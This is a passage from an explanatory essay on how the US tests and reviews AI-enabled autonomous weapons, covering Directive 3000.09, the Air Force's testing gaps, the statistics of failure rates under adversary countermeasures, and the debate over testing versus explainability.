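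Developers have to verify and validate the weapon's hardware and software, meaning they check that it matches its specification and suits its purpose. They also have to test the whole system realistically. Together with training and doctrine, this work must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon

- works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures"
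- completes each attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator
- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these things. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called the new wording softer. It is also easier to defend, since no finite test can ensure that a rare failure won't happen. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" or give an acceptable failure rate. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

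Its definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so a weapon that attacks a decoy can count as having failed even if every component worked as built. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so a weapon that never fired would not meet the requirement.

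The directive also requires that any software change after the first round of operational testing be tested, with automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the algorithms quickly with new data. These two requirements are hard to meet together. Quick retraining helps against a new disguise, but by the 3/n rule, developers need 30,000 random trials without a failure to show that the retrained version fails less than once in 10,000 encounters.

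Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that target only objects and defend bases or ships with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, but not the testing requirements.

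### What the Air Force could not yet test

These rules assume that the armed forces know how to run such tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined whether the US Air Force did. The Air Force has tested aircraft and weapons for 75 years, with trained staff, steady funding and dedicated organisations. Yet Federal News Network reported that, according to the study, the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with anything close to the rigour it demands for other weapons. It had built its test facilities for physical systems. The problem was common across federal agencies.

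Blatt (2023) wrote in the Academies' news release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*, that the Air Force needed to invest in governance, staff, research, digital infrastructure, test processes, experiments and standards suited to AI.

Testing is also harder in defence programmes because one organisation builds the system and a government organisation tests it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that this separation makes many methods from machine learning research inadequate for defence purchases. Black-box methods such as falsification and adaptive stress testing should be less affected than most, because they don't need access to the network's internals, which a government tester might not have.

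Official guidance has since filled some of the gaps. The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), in force since December 2024, sets out procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done during development. Its methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail; runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system while it operates; and data analysis to support "quantified risks". NSPM-11 then called for standard methods for testing AI in national security by 3 October 2026, to be published only "where appropriate".

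Published results are much scarcer than guidance. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review process. Little had changed when DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No failure rate appears to be public for learned target recognition in any American weapon in service.

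The lawmaker in that headline is Senator Ruben Gallego. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing but also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the new directive shortened testing. Congress may decide some of this itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes competing provisions in the House and Senate defence bills, with the House version leaving more to the Pentagon.

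### When an opponent chooses the conditions

In war, an opponent who learns which conditions a weapon handles badly can make them more common, whereas low sun doesn't become more common just because a car's camera handles it badly. This adaptation affects each of the three kinds of search differently.

Of the testing methods, falsification loses the least value when applied to weapons. If a network labels a tractor as a tank in a scene that testers can reproduce, that is a real failure, however rare the scene was in the past. An opponent can also make an exotic case common, which weakens the usual complaint that falsification finds exotic cases.

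A search that finds no failures is even less reassuring for weapons than for cars. Suppose a recogniser has 20 separate weaknesses, and each test has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing any particular one. After 10,000 tests, the testers have a 63% chance of having found each weakness. If all 20 contribute equally to the risk and engineers repair all those found, the average risk falls by 63%, which is good progress against accidents. But the chance of having found all 20 is only about one in 10,000, and an opponent needs only one that remains. Testers can also find only failures involving disguises that they thought to include and that their simulator can render accurately.

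Testers also need to look for ways an adversary could make the weapon attack the wrong thing, not only ways to hide from it. Gallego points out that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after an incident involving allies or civilians. An adversary might therefore try to provoke one.

Most-likely failure search has a harder problem, because the opponent can change which failures are likely. One remedy is to divide each scenario into two parts. Chance still governs the weather and sensor noise, so the search can keep rewarding likely values there. For the part that the opponent controls, the tester can replace the logarithm of the probability with a penalty for the resources the opponent would need. The search then looks for a failure that the opponent could cause with few resources and a high chance of success. The tester still has to estimate those resources and decide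 how to weigh them against probability, and a new material or tactic can make the estimates obsolete.

The failure probability is the most fragile result. It is a sum over all the conditions the weapon might meet:

failure probability = the sum over conditions c of P(c) × f(c),

where P(c) is the share of encounters that take place in condition c and f(c) is the chance of failure in that condition. Suppose a recogniser fails whenever a vehicle is under a certain kind of netting and never otherwise. If one encounter in 10,000 involves such netting, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If the opponent then makes the netting a hundred times more common, the failure probability is 1 in 100.

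The original estimate of the failure probability was correct when the testers made it, and plain simulation would have needed about a million runs to measure that probability to within 10%. With netting on every vehicle, this weapon would always fail, even though the network has not changed. The representativeness objection is much harder to answer for weapons because an opponent can deliberately make real use differ from the test. An opponent who knows a weapon's weaknesses can push its failure probability towards the largest f(c), so the worst condition matters more than the average one.

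An opponent can also make a weapon more dangerous to civilians without disguising anything. Suppose a recogniser flags 99% of military vehicles and 0.1% of civilian ones as targets, and the opponent moves 90 of its 100 vehicles out of the area:

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles in the area | 100 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles in the area | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 99 | 9.9 |
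| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Civilian share of all flagged vehicles | 9% | 50% |

The recogniser's error rates are the same in both columns, but the share of flagged vehicles that are military falls from nine in ten in the test report to half. A commander who still relied on the test figure would place too much trust in each flag.

Importance sampling can still be useful after such a change. Suppose testers drew half of 1,000 runs from scenes with netting, and nearly all of those 500 runs failed. If netting appears in one encounter in 10,000, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated failure rate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If reports then show that netting has become a hundred times more common, the testers can change the weight to 0.02 and get a new estimate of about 1 in 100 without running more simulations. This works only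 for conditions that the original runs included. If the opponent invents a new kind of cover, the old runs contain no examples to reweight.

It therefore makes sense to report a separate failure probability, f(c), for each countermeasure c instead of a single overall figure. The White House defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Each f(c) measures reliability in one condition. Together they give some evidence of robustness, but only against the countermeasures tested.

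Such figures would still need updating during a war, and errors may be hard to count. By the 3/n rule, a failure that occurs on average once in 100 attacks has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 300. Even when one occurs, investigators may be unable to inspect what the weapon hit.

### Can test results replace an explanation?

Testers can measure how often a neural network mistakes a tractor for a tank without knowing why it does so. People disagree about whether such measurements can ever be enough to justify using the network in a weapon.

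American policy relies mainly on testing. The 2023 directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but it qualifies this with the word "appropriate" and doesn't define "explainable". The updated directive must be consistent with NSPM-11, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable but doesn't list explainability.

The case for relying on tests is that a commander needs to know what a weapon will do, and explaining how it works is useful only if that helps predict what it will do. Soldiers can't fully explain how they recognise a tank either, and decoys fool them too. If a recogniser makes fewer mistakes than a soldier in the same conditions, refusing to use it until someone can explain it could lead to more deaths. Limiting where and how long the weapon operates also reduces the range of conditions that testers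 have to cover.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, takes a stricter view and in 2021 called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require the people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from military targets, and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who can't foresee what will set off a weapon has little basis for either judgement. The committee also recommended limits on the targets, duration and area of use of weapons it would not ban, similar to the limits defenders of testing rely on.

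*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability (how well people can anticipate a system's behaviour) from understandability (how well they can grasp the reasons for it). A network may be predictable in familiar conditions even if nobody understands it. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) warns that problems with data could make some military systems fail in ways that nobody can anticipate. Operators would know that failures were possible, but not when or how they would happen.

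The driving model PlanT 2.0 shows why it might matter to understand which cues a model relies on. It responded to the traffic cones at a construction site and not to the obstruction, so anyone who knew this could have predicted that it would fail at a site without cones. Similarly, someone who knew that a recogniser relied on the dust behind a moving tank could predict that it would miss a parked one, even if no test had included parked tanks. Such predictions are more valuable against an adaptive opponent, because tests can't include countermeasures that don't exist yet.

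Defenders of testing can answer that researchers found PlanT's dependence on cones through a test. Current methods for explaining networks, such as Safaei and colleagues' maps of what an output depends on, are also limited, and a plausible but wrong explanation could make a commander overconfident. Explanations therefore seem most useful for suggesting what to test next.

A weapon could have a lower average error rate than soldiers and still carry a greater risk of many errors at once. Different soldiers make different mistakes, but every copy of a network has the same weaknesses, so a disguise that works against one missile may work against every missile that uses the same network.

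Human supervision is the usual safeguard against this, but the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. An operator also needs enough time and information to notice a mistake. A crew defending a ship in open water against incoming missiles may have only seconds, but few civilian objects there resemble a missile, and testers can cover many of the likely attacks. When a drone searches for vehicles in a town, the mix of civilian and military traffic can change daily, so test results alone are a much weaker justification for relying on the drone.
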